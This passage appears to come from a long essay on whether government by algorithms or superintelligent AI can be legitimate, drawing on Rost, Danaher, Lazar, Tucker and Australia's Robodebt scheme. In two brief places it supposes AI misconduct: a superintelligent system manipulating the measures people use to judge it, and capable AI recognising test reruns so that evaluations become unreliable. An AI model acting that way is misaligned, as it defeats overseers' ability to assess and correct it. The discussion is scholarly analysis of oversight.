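All these theories assume that people can judge how they are governed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that these theories depend on a rough similarity in ability between the governors and the governed. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking compliance with treaties. The system tries to do that job, and people may suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically.

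Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions, including accountability and openness to correction, and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, by keeping the system within its mandate and by preventing its breakdown from causing everything else to fail. He thinks philosophers need new theories for the other two conditions, legitimacy and freedom from domination.

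He considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimacy, because people don't need to follow an authority's reasoning if they can assess its record. But they would have to compare that record with what would have happened otherwise, and a system that reshaped whole economies would leave little to compare its record with. The system could also predict how people would measure its performance and then influence the measurements. Rost sees a regress here for instrumentalists too. People need suitable measures of success to know that the system produces good results, and judging whether the measures are suitable may require the abilities they lack.

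This is a serious problem, but Rost overstates it. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced. A patient who knows no medicine can tell that she can walk again, and citizens would notice if a famine ended. Citizens also know something about their own values that no measure can replace. The regress is much more troubling for policies whose effects are slow or hard to see, such as a pension reform whose benefits arrive in 40 years. There, the further the system's ability exceeds people's, the more likely it is to be right, but the harder it is for anyone to confirm that it is.

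The worry about domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone they don't control could interfere in their choices, even if that person never does. Rost concludes that even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate us unless we could effectively contest its decisions. Arneson tests Pettit's view by imagining a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop people from crossing but is utterly determined not to. Travellers have no reason to fear the troll or bow to it, so it is hard to see what they have lost. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Morgan Luck similarly argues that if rule by a super-AI would be bad, it would not be because people had lost freedom to the right kind of agent. But both replies depend on knowing the ruler's character. Nobody can yet inspect an AI system and establish that it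 will never interfere wrongly, or that its owners won't change it, and people who can't be sure of this have good reason to want control.

Rost anticipates the objection that his conditions guarantee the result because they come from theories about people governing people. He replies that a rigged test would not give mixed results for existing institutions, as his does. That reply is weak, because humans of ordinary ability run all of those institutions, so the results can't show whether the test is fair to anything else. He is more convincing when he argues that the theories' assumptions should be stated openly. His standard is also very strict, since a proposal that fails any of the six conditions is inadequate, yet he concedes that existing independent agencies don't fully meet them all. A superintelligent treaty inspector could therefore fail his test and still have as good a claim to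 the job as the human inspectors it replaced.

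## Must people be able to understand and challenge the decision?

Suppose the epidemic algorithm orders the café owner to close but lets the café across the road stay open. She asks the health ministry why. An official replies that the system weighed several thousand facts about the neighbourhood, and that nobody at the ministry can say which of them mattered. The order may well be a good one. Danaher thinks it still has a flaw, because she can't take part in a decision she can't follow. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

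1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He modelled it on Estlund's argument about rule by experts, with algorithms in place of the experts. He worries that the algorithms are opaque, which is a different concern from the more familiar one that governments collect and use data in secret. Even if the ministry published all its code and data, the café owner might still not understand the decision.

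Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to show how opacity can develop gradually. Warehouse staff used to shelve books with books and kettles with kettles. Amazon's software now assigns each item to wherever there is space, which wastes less room, but workers can no longer find anything without the software's directions. They know what the system is for and roughly how it works, but none of them could do the same task themselves. Danaher fears that public decisions could become opaque in the same way as useful systems are adopted one by one.

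The first premise depends on how much people must understand. Danaher says that if the state is to respect taxpayers as moral equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders. Knowing that the system does this isn't enough, but they needn't grasp every detail. To support the second premise, he points out that companies and governments guard their systems, that machine learning produces rules no person wrote, and that programmers build new software on top of old software by other teams. Engineers can make some systems easier to interpret, though this sometimes makes them less accurate. But they usually mean easier for other engineers to interpret, which doesn't help the café owner.

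### Why not refuse such systems?

Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of opaque systems. Tax agencies are short of staff and miss much evasion, and algorithms can help them recover money that pays for public services. Algorithms may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated profiling can protect minorities from officials' hidden biases, and he suspects that some of the public's unease comes from a majority that prefers officials biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can introduce their own biases, but he accepts that refusing a system can sacrifice fairness as well as results.

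He therefore looks for ways to keep the systems while still letting people understand them. European law had required human review of important automated decisions since 1995, but a reviewer can check little if nobody can interpret the system. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and judges have to trust them, and experts end up ruling instead of algorithms. Drugs or implants that sharpened people's thinking might narrow the gap between experts and everyone else, but wouldn't bring anyone close to matching a system that handles billions of data points. Citizens could also record officials at work, as some campaigners suggest, but a recording would not show how the software reached its result.

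Danaher also considers giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the other algorithms in their lives. He doubts this would work, partly because people would depend on whoever built the assistants. He also notes that when he was writing, teams of people and computers played the best chess, but top players often made poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too much. A partnership that succeeds because the human defers doesn't help the human understand the computer's choices. Danaher ends pessimistically, though he thinks some combination of review and enhancement might be enough.

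The assistant looks more promising now than it did in 2016. A language model can read a benefits letter, the relevant statute and a page of code, and explain in plain words where they conflict. But it can work only with what the agency discloses. If the agency's system is opaque, the assistant may give the café owner a plausible but false explanation of her closure order.

### What voters and officials actually know

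Danaher's first premise may also set a higher standard for algorithms than anyone applies to human government. Most voters know little about how officials make policy, which is reasonable enough, since learning takes time and one vote rarely changes anything. Officials may not know their own reasons either. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer concluded that judges' stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what influenced their sentences. In one study they described, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If a judge's explanation is often a rationalisation, we lose less than it seems when we replace it with an accurate but opaque prediction.

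Refusing a useful system can also harm the people with the least influence. Given the results of Grimon and Mills's child protection trial, more children would probably be hurt if a county withheld the risk score until every parent understood it.

Ignorance is still harmful, though. Learning to read an algorithm takes time and money, and the people whom welfare and policing systems score are often the least able to pay. A government can't claim that these people understand its decisions just because a statistician could. If opacity reduces legitimacy, it does so most for people who already have little say.

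The comparison with human government is a strong argument against requiring every citizen to understand every system, but a weaker one against requiring that somebody be able to find out how a system works. Voters who know nothing about a ministry still benefit if a journalist or a lawyer can obtain its rules and show that they are wrong. Even a judge who rationalises a decision puts reasons on record, and an appeal court can reject bad reasons without knowing how the judge actually reached the decision.

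Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, challenges the link between opacity and illegitimacy more directly. He accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so philosophers' standards for human rulers apply less strongly to them. He concludes that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

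A flood that closes a café doesn't wrong the owner by giving no reasons, though a minister who closed it without explanation might. If an algorithm is more like the flood, it doesn't wrong her by giving none either. This is a difficulty for critics of a ruler like Lechterman's algocrat, which has nobody behind it. But in existing systems a ministry chose the algorithm and will fine the owner if she opens. The ministry has obligations, and it can't shed them by passing the work to something that has none. If it could, she would lose her claim to reasons without anyone violating it, which seems a good objection to handing over the decision.

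### What governments should explain, and to whom

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that governments owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. On his view, the public must be able to find out whether those who govern have a right to their power and use it properly.

Lazar gives the example of a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents as litter constables, tells them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The town did appoint him, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the constable has no authority over you, because authorisation doesn't work if nobody can check it. Consent is similar, since people can't knowingly give or withdraw consent to something hidden from them.

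Because Lazar's explanations are for the community, a government doesn't have to explain each decision to each person. It has to be able to satisfy a reasonably competent citizen who asks. Nor does that citizen need to know how a neural network works inside. Lazar's questions are more ordinary ones:

- Which rules does the system apply, and did anyone change them to suit the software?
- What data did it use, and was that data appropriate?
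- Does it treat similar cases alike?
- Would a trivial change in the data, or another equally accurate model, have reversed the result?
- Who made each choice along the way, and who authorised them?

The health ministry could answer most of these even if its model were opaque. To test whether the system treats similar cafés alike, for example, it could change one fact about the owner's street and run the model again. People can therefore learn a good deal about a system without seeing inside it, which weakens Danaher's second premise. Lazar still thinks something is lost when they can't see inside. He compares a community that relies on models it doesn't understand to a person who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well. That person is less in charge of their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

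Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that opening up the system or telling people what would have changed their result can seem to empower citizens while leaving them dependent on others. If the ministry told the café owner that she could have stayed open with four fewer tables, she would know how to comply next time, but she still couldn't tell whether the number of tables should matter or whether the ministry's claim was true. Pamuk instead wants explanations that help the public scrutinise the system.

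An instrumentalist will object that accuracy matters more, since most patients would prefer an effective treatment that doctors can't explain to a less effective one that they can. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. He thinks governments often have none of these advantages. He goes too far when he says randomised trials could not conceivably be used for pretrial detention, because they have been used in bail cases in Wisconsin and Utah. But the differences in trust and shared goals remain, and they matter most when an agency wants to save money at the expense of the people it assesses.

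Lazar also says that people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. That won't persuade Arneson, who would judge the overthrow by its results.

### Who answers when the algorithm is wrong?

Explanations also let people hold officials to account. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* compares complaints to fire alarms. People who can't understand a decision can't contest it, so the agency never learns that something is wrong. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* says that having to account for a system makes officials spell out its goals, and may reveal a breach that nobody anticipated when parliament passed the law.

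McEvoy treats accountability as a way to prevent repeated errors. An algorithm could do well by that standard, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every office overnight, whereas a ministry that dismisses a careless official may keep ten colleagues with the same habits. On this view, nobody needs to take the blame as long as the mistake doesn't happen again.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) understand responsibility differently in *The Responsibilities of Agents*. They argue that being morally responsible for something means that others may properly demand that you account for it, including your reasons and intentions. This demand concerns what has already happened, so it still applies after an engineer has fixed the fault.

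They call one way of dodging it "agency laundering". Imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. Her colleagues would be furious if she did it herself, so she gives the decision to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone. When the subject's supporters complain, she says that the committee decided. Abolishing the subject may have been sensible, and she had the power to do it, but she should not have sent her critics to the wrong people. If she had set up the committee because she sincerely believed in sharing decisions, it would not have been agency laundering, even if she could have predicted the vote.

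More formally, a person launders their agency when they

1. are responsible for some matter,
2. give something else a causal part in it,
3. present that thing as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable,
4. thereby obscure how far they caused the result themselves, and
5. as a result, fail to account properly for what happened.

The paper accuses the Houston school district of doing this with EVAAS, software that rated teachers using their pupils' test scores. The district dismissed teachers whom the software rated as ineffective, and defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress depends on more than their teacher, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. Teachers also couldn't check their ratings, because each rating depended on all the others, so recalculating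 one meant recalculating them all. When a dismissed teacher asked for reasons, the district described the software's merits, but it should have explained why it was using the software to judge her.

Rubel and colleagues contrast this with a Wisconsin case in which a judge cited COMPAS risk scores when sentencing a man named Loomis. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons. It also barred courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this leaves responsibility with the judge, but they admit that he may have been inventing reasons for a conclusion that the software had suggested. His written explanation would look the same either way, so a duty to give reasons makes an official answerable for a decision but can't guarantee that the official made it.

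Responsibility can also disappear without anyone trying to hide it. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost because nobody can trace it clearly to a person. A ministry buys a system, the vendor updates it and a caseworker applies the result, and each can honestly say that someone else made the decision. Schmitz and Bryson argue that these sinks come from choices in designing the software and the organisation around it, so governments can avoid them. Outsourcing makes this harder. *The contractual vacuum* points out that the agency remains formally responsible for a decision while the vendor may hold the information a court would need to review it.

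### Could a gap in responsibility be welcome?

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that it is sometimes better if nobody is responsible. He has in mind choices in which every option violates some serious obligation. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator must fail one of them, and her obligation to that patient remains even if she had a good reason for her choice. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher compares moral conflicts to conflicts between desires rather than beliefs. If you give up New York for a holiday in Aruba, you may go on wishing you had seen New York, whereas if you find out that you were married on a Saturday, you stop believing that it was a Friday. Danaher thinks moral conflicts arise constantly in public life, for instance whenever a government divides money between health and education.

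People cope by telling themselves that there was no real conflict, by accepting responsibility, or by getting someone else to choose. Getting someone else to choose usually moves the burden to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at horrifying material so that its users don't have to. Danaher assumes that a machine would not suffer this way. But he thinks we get the full benefit of delegating to a machine only if we resist tracing responsibility back to the people who handed over the choice.

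The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees, arguing that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a decision even when the outcome is blameworthy. For example, two farmers who can't agree on how to share a field may be right to ask an arbitrator, and they don't have to defend where the arbitrator puts the boundary. He adds that in a tragic case, it would often have been unfair to blame the managers even if they had made the choice themselves. To stop officials from abusing this excuse, he wants them to discuss openly, before delegating, whether the choice is tragic. He also suggests insurance funds that compensate people without holding any individual liable.

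Danaher's argument is a good reason to spare people blame, but a weaker reason to excuse them from answering questions about the decision. A doctor who did nothing wrong can still owe the dead patient's family an explanation of how she chose. Danaher's own premises also support this. If an obligation to the patient remains after the choice, a person must hold it, because a machine can't.

He even suggests that an opaque system may be preferable in tragic cases, because spelling out the trade-offs makes them harder to live with. In 2016 he had insisted that people be able to examine the factors behind a decision. His mixed account of legitimacy allows exceptions, but tragic cases seem a strange choice for one, since the family has more reason than anyone to ask what those factors were.

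### Robodebt

The problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme was a bad calculation, not a tragic choice. The government introduced the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. Unless the person supplied better information, the software spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

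An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100. Jo works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full A$500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. The software averages her annual earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have qualified for only A$50, so the software calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

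Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but it goes wrong for those with casual or seasonal work, who are more likely to need benefits. As Lazar notes, the errors fell hardest on those who could least afford them. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

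Challenging a debt under Robodebt was difficult. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, whereas officials had previously checked many discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. Some recipients took their cases to a tribunal and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt existed. The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher division, which published its decisions, so each ruling helped one person and the scheme continued. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government recalculated it as zero, so the court didn't have to rule on the method. The government didn't concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case Deanna Amato had brought.

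A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law, and that the cabinet approved the scheme without being told. Holmes recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the algorithms.

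Robodebt's formula was simple enough to work out by hand, so it was not opaque in Danaher's sense. But few recipients knew what the formula was, and those who found out couldn't get it stopped. An intelligible rule therefore gives people little protection unless they can also see it and appeal to someone with the power to overturn it for everybody. The case is also weak evidence against capable AI, since a modern language model with access to the statute might well have spotted the legal problem. But the government's own lawyers spotted it too, and the scheme went ahead anyway.

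### What a consequentialist can count

A consequentialist can condemn Robodebt without a theory of legitimacy. It took money from people who didn't owe it, frightened many more and cost the government far more than it saved. Its burdens fell on the poor, which makes it worse still for anyone who values equality. The losses grew for more than two years because the government ignored early tribunal rulings, which is a strong practical reason for publicity and effective appeals. Similar reasoning supports much of what Danaher and Lazar ask for, because people who understand a decision can help to correct it.

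But that defence weakens as systems improve. Suppose a future benefits system makes only ten mistakes a year, each costing the claimant A$1,000, and an appeals office costs A$1 million a year to run. On those figures, the government should close the office and spend the money on something else. The ten claimants could still complain that the government took what was theirs and gave them no way to challenge it. A consequentialist can treat being heard as a good in itself, but it would have to be worth more than A$99,000 to each claimant to justify keeping the office open. If the system made only five mistakes a year, that figure would rise to A$199,000.

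Lazar's complaint about unauthorised power is also hard to restate as a complaint about outcomes. Averaging would have produced the correct debt for someone who had been overpaid and whose earnings never varied, so she would have lost only what she owed. Lazar thinks a person in her position may have no complaint, but that the rest of the public does, because the government used a power it didn't have. A consequentialist can answer that officials who get away with this will do something worse later. That is usually a sensible prediction, but Lazar's objection doesn't depend on it.

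The demand for an answer is the most personal of these complaints. By the time the royal commission began its hearings, the government had abandoned averaging and refunded the money. The inquiry could still help prevent similar schemes, so McEvoy would have had a reason to support it. But the witnesses included mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. These mothers had a claim to know what officials had done and why, whether or not the answers would improve future schemes.

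Similarly, the Australian government would have owed the A$751 million in refunds to the people it had taken the money from even if spending it on hospitals would have done more good. A consequentialist can say that governments should repay what they wrongly take because people will trust them more if they do, but that reason would not require repayment if the hospitals did more good even allowing for the loss of trust.

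## What does delegation to expert agencies show?

Elected governments already hand many decisions to people voters can't remove. Central bankers set interest rates, regulators decide which medicines pharmacies may sell, and inspectors close restaurants. Few people think all of this is illegitimate, so a defender of the epidemic algorithm could ask why the algorithm's power needs a stronger justification than a central banker's. The answer depends on what justified giving central bankers their power.

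### Politics and administration

One old justification for delegating to experts is that they only carry out what politicians have decided. Woodrow Wilson, later the US president, wrote in 1887 that "administrative questions are not political questions". American reformers of the time wanted to stop politicians from rewarding supporters with government jobs. Politicians would set the tasks, and trained officials would carry them out without interference. Sætra's proposal has much the same structure, with AI in place of the officials.

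By the 1950s most American scholars of public administration had rejected the idea that policy can be separated from administration. Luther Gulick had argued in 1933 that any official with discretion is bound to make policy. Paul Appleby added in 1949 that where officials draw the boundary depends on their level. They see whatever their own level or a higher one decides as "policy", and whatever they can leave to a lower level as "administration". In Poland, the target of placing 60% of the unemployed in the middle profile was policy to a caseworker, but parliament could see it as administration.

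Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, replies that the critics attacked a cruder idea than Wilson's. Wilson wanted to keep officials out of politics, but he never claimed that they make no choices. Evidence that officials help shape policy can't refute a view about how government ought to work. Overeem borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. He argues that officials who use discretion stay subordinate to the politicians who set its limits.

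That defence works when the limits are firm. But American law requires the agency that regulates broadcasting to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", which rules out very little. A programmer or language model applying such a phrase would have to decide most of what the legislature left open.

### Professional standards or outside control

Once scholars accepted that officials make policy, they disagreed about how to control them. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist, argued in 1940 that legislatures could not control officials closely and should not try. He thought it was more important that officials feel responsible, and that this feeling came from professional standards and attention to public feeling. Herman Finer answered that democracy required extensive outside control. Friedrich had begun his essay with the Munich Pact of 1938, and Finer took him to be suggesting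 that answering to Parliament had not made the British government act responsibly.

Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, describes accountability as obeying orders and responsibility as acting on one's judgement of the greater good. The two can conflict. If a minister tells health officials to hide an alarming forecast, accountability in this sense requires them to obey, but responsibility may lead them to refuse.

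Engineers could try to build an algorithm of either kind. One that followed instructions exactly would suit Finer, provided the people instructing it answered to parliament, but it would also be the obedient machine Livermore fears. An algorithm trained to refuse harmful orders would have something like the inner check Friedrich wanted. But a doctor or an engineer learns professional standards from colleagues, who can judge the work and expel people who fall short. The company that makes an AI system chooses most of the system's standards and can change them in the next version.

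Those standards already differ between companies. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a test of four language models on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When this meant pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, all four favored acting more than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge, or letting a patient die who would otherwise have survived, Anthropic's Claude largely rejected the sacrifice and the other three accepted it. A ministry that relied on such a model could change its policy on sacrificing the few for the many just by switching suppliers.

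Finer's approach has an advantage with software because inspectors can rerun a case with one fact changed, as the health ministry could with its cafés. An official would soon realise that the repeated case was a test. Capable AI systems may realise this too, which would make the results less reliable.

### Why central banks are independent

Central banks are the strongest precedent for giving experts power over policy itself, since interest rates affect nearly everyone. The usual argument for their independence is more about trust than knowledge, because politicians struggle to make promises about inflation that people will believe.

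Firms and unions agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then break its promise. A simple version of the economists' model gives the government's loss as

loss = ½ × inflation² − 4 × (inflation − expected inflation).

The first part is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of surprising people. (The 4 is invented.) If everyone believed a promise of zero inflation, the government could keep it and have a loss of 0, or produce 4% inflation and have a loss of −8, which is a gain. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%. Keeping the promise would now cause unemployment and a loss of 16, so the government produces the 4% they expect. This creates no extra jobs and results in a loss of 8. The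 government would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise.

Giving the decision to an independent central bank is one way to achieve this. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, calls the problem one of credible commitment. He explains that politicians want to be popular now, while central bankers want a reputation for doing the job the law gave them. For this to work, the law must define the job clearly, and society must be able to honour people for doing it.

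Tucker thinks delegation requires expertise, but that expertise alone can't justify it. If experts merely know more than politicians, they can publish their advice and let the politicians decide. This gives McEvoy a better reason to stop at consulting algorithms than her own premises do. However expert an algorithm is, politicians can treat its output as advice, so anyone who wants to give it power has to identify a benefit that advice can't provide. An instrumentalist might answer that politicians will ignore good advice. Sometimes they will, but voters can then compare the advice with what happened and vote them out.

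Nobody would have reason to trust an algorithm to keep a policy promise if the finance minister could retrain it a week before polling day, even though the algorithm has no elections to win. The commitment would come from a law against such interference, and the same law could protect a committee of people. A published program would at least let everyone see in advance how it would respond to events. Economists have proposed fixed rules for monetary policy for similar reasons. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, quotes the economist Lawrence Summers, who argued in 1991 that countries should avoid such rules and design good institutions instead.

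By 2017 Summers had doubts about the institutions. He told Tucker that monetary policy had become more political, and that the argument from commitment had lost its force because the main problem was now too little inflation. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008. The stimulus was unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and people wouldn't have trusted politicians not to let inflation shrink the government's debts. The return of high inflation in 2021 also weakens Summers's objection.

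Tucker also makes a constitutional argument for central bank independence. Inflation works like a tax because it reduces the real value of the money people hold and of what the government owes them. In a democracy, the legislature is supposed to control taxes. A president or prime minister who controlled the money supply could raise revenue without the legislature's consent, so someone else should control the money supply. This argument would support independence even if central bankers set interest rates no better than ministers do.

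### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Tucker points out in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that people can't vote out the unelected officials who govern them, and that courts can't make up for this by checking that agencies obey the law. He thinks this lack of a vote matters most after a disaster. Voters can dismiss a failed government and keep their faith in the system, but they can't do this when a central bank fails, so they need to understand why it has its power.

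He sets seven conditions for giving power to an independent agency, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. Suppose that parliament has decided how many lost school days are as bad as one death, and wants to make the epidemic algorithm's orders binding. Taking the conditions in turn:

1. *The goal can be specified.* Parliament's formula is more precise than most statutes, although it covers only deaths and schooling.
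2. *Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.* Epidemics are certainly costly, but people's willingness to accept closures can change within months.
3. *There is a problem of credible commitment.* There may be one. A government that promises to act early may lose its nerve just before Christmas, and shops that expect this won't prepare. But if the algorithm's only advantage is that it knows more, it should advise.
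4. *The policy tools are likely to work, and there are experts outside the agency.* University epidemiologists can study school closures. They can judge the algorithm only if the ministry and its supplier let them test it.
5. *The agency won't make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power.* Closing schools protects mostly older people at the expense of children. Parliament has fixed the overall trade-off, but the algorithm would still choose which towns and which pupils bear the loss.
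6. *The legislature can oversee both the agency and the arrangement as a whole.* A committee could question the officials who run the algorithm, but it would need its own experts to tell whether their answers were right.
7. *Society can offer the esteem that keeps policymakers loyal to the goal.* The algorithm's engineers may care about public esteem, but there is little reason to think that the algorithm does.

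The last condition shouldn't disqualify the algorithm by itself. Tucker includes it because people are tempted to abandon their mandate, and a system that reliably kept to its goal wouldn't need an incentive to do so. But it is hard to show that a system will keep to its goal. The fifth condition is a more serious obstacle. Tucker leaves taxes and social security to politicians because those policies determine who gets what, and much of epidemic policy does too.

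A panel of human epidemiologists would fail the fifth condition for the same reason. An algorithm that set interest rates might meet it about as well as a central bank does, and its results would be easier to monitor because statisticians publish inflation figures every month. Tucker's conditions therefore restrict which subjects a legislature may delegate more than who or what it may delegate them to.

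Tucker's rules for designing an agency are harder for an algorithm to meet. He wants a committee to discuss and vote on decisions, with one vote per member, because this spreads power and lets the public see where the experts disagree. Five copies of one model would probably all vote the same way. He also wants legislators who set several goals to rank them strictly, so that the second counts only when the first is satisfied. This suits a central bank that must put price stability first. In an epidemic, an algorithm that put preventing deaths first would close every school for a year to save one life. A formula that weights the goals avoids that result, and if parliament sets the weights, it also serves Tucker's purpose of stopping agencies from making the large trade-offs themselves.

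Tucker accepts that society misses a chance to be better off when politicians keep a decision that could go to an agency meeting his conditions. If no agency could meet them, he calls political control "sensible". An instrumentalist would object that people lose just as much in the second case if experts would have decided better. To answer this, Tucker would have to appeal to the democratic values behind his conditions, or to the risk that people stop trusting a government they can't remove.

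Many human agencies don't meet Tucker's standard either. He describes bank supervision as a "trust us" regime because supervisors say they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition. Legislators therefore can't judge their work until a bank fails. It would be inconsistent to forbid an algorithm from doing something because of a fault that we tolerate in people. Tucker avoids this inconsistency, since he thinks some existing experts should give up power.

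### Participation, results and process

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, for example in free elections, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. He applied the distinction to the European Union, whose voters have little direct influence on the European Commission but may value what the EU achieves, such as a common market. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials turn public demands into policy, including whether they are open and accountable. These ideas resemble the philosophers' proceduralism and instrumentalism, but researchers often use them to measure perceived legitimacy, which is how legitimate people believe an institution is.

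The public can oppose a policy that has good outcomes. Gilley (2016), in *Technocracy and democracy as spheres of justice in public policy*, gives the example of Singapore, whose government decided in 2005 to allow casinos. At a public forum the year before, 52% had opposed them outright and another 30% had opposed them unless there were strong safeguards. Gilley estimates that the casinos added about $1.5 billion a year to the economy. Even if they caused all of the country's roughly 27,000 gambling addictions, each would have to cost more than about $55,000 a year to cancel out the gain, and the usual estimates are between $1,000 and $10,000. He concludes that the decision was just by the standards of policy analysis but unjust by those of democracy, and that neither should simply override the other.

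By 2013 only a quarter of Singaporeans still opposed the casinos outright. Whether the results persuaded them or they got used to the casinos, their later approval doesn't show that the government had a right to overrule them in 2005. The same applies to a government that imposes an algorithm and waits for people to like it.

Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested how people react when AI makes a political decision. In April 2019 they showed 572 members of a German online panel a description of how the EU divides up its annual budget. They chose at random whether each person read that politicians decided alone, that an AI system decided alone, or that AI made proposals and politicians passed them. Everyone saw the same budget. Participants then rated the decision on five-point scales. Compared with the ratings when politicians decided alone, the results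 were:

| What participants rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness and suitability of the process (throughput) | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of achieving the EU's goals (output) | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

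People in Starke and Lünich's study thought AI would achieve the EU's goals less well than politicians, even though the budget was identical. The researchers had expected the opposite. Knowing who had decided therefore affected what people thought of the result. Keeping politicians involved removed most of AI's disadvantage, but people still felt they had less influence when AI made the proposals. They felt they had little influence even under the politicians' procedure, which they rated only 1.9 out of 5 for participation.

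The differences were fairly small, and the volunteers were not representative of Germany, let alone the EU. They were also judging an imaginary system years before most people had used a language model. McEvoy has in mind an AI with a better record than politicians, but nobody told the volunteers that this one had such a record. The experiment therefore shows that people don't assume an AI's decisions are good, but not how they would react to proof that they are.

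People may dislike losing influence because they value it, or because they expect worse decisions without it. In a laboratory experiment by Engel and his colleagues, participants earned money from a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, a random draw chose the recipient, but participants could pay to replace the draw with a vote. When the vote gave them more influence, they paid more for it and were more honest in paying their tax. But most also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that participants wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred.

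If he is right, many people might give up influence to an algorithm that reliably did what they wanted. The experiment can't establish that, because its alternative to voting was a lottery, and someone who pays to escape a lottery may care about results, being heard, or both. A better test would offer a choice between voting and an algorithm that predicted the voters' wishes perfectly, because anyone who paid to vote would then be paying for influence itself.

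Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, expects that good results won't be enough to win acceptance. Social media companies let far more people publish and organise, but the public still came to question why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a similar crisis of legitimacy. Abiri suggests that the rules be written by institutions people already recognise and explained in familiar terms, and that people get a real chance to challenge them.

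### Does automation waste an agency's expertise?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so American agencies that write binding rules need a special justification. The standard one is that modern life is too complicated for Congress, whereas agencies have experts and can react quickly. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that agencies undermine this justification when they hand their work to systems they don't understand.

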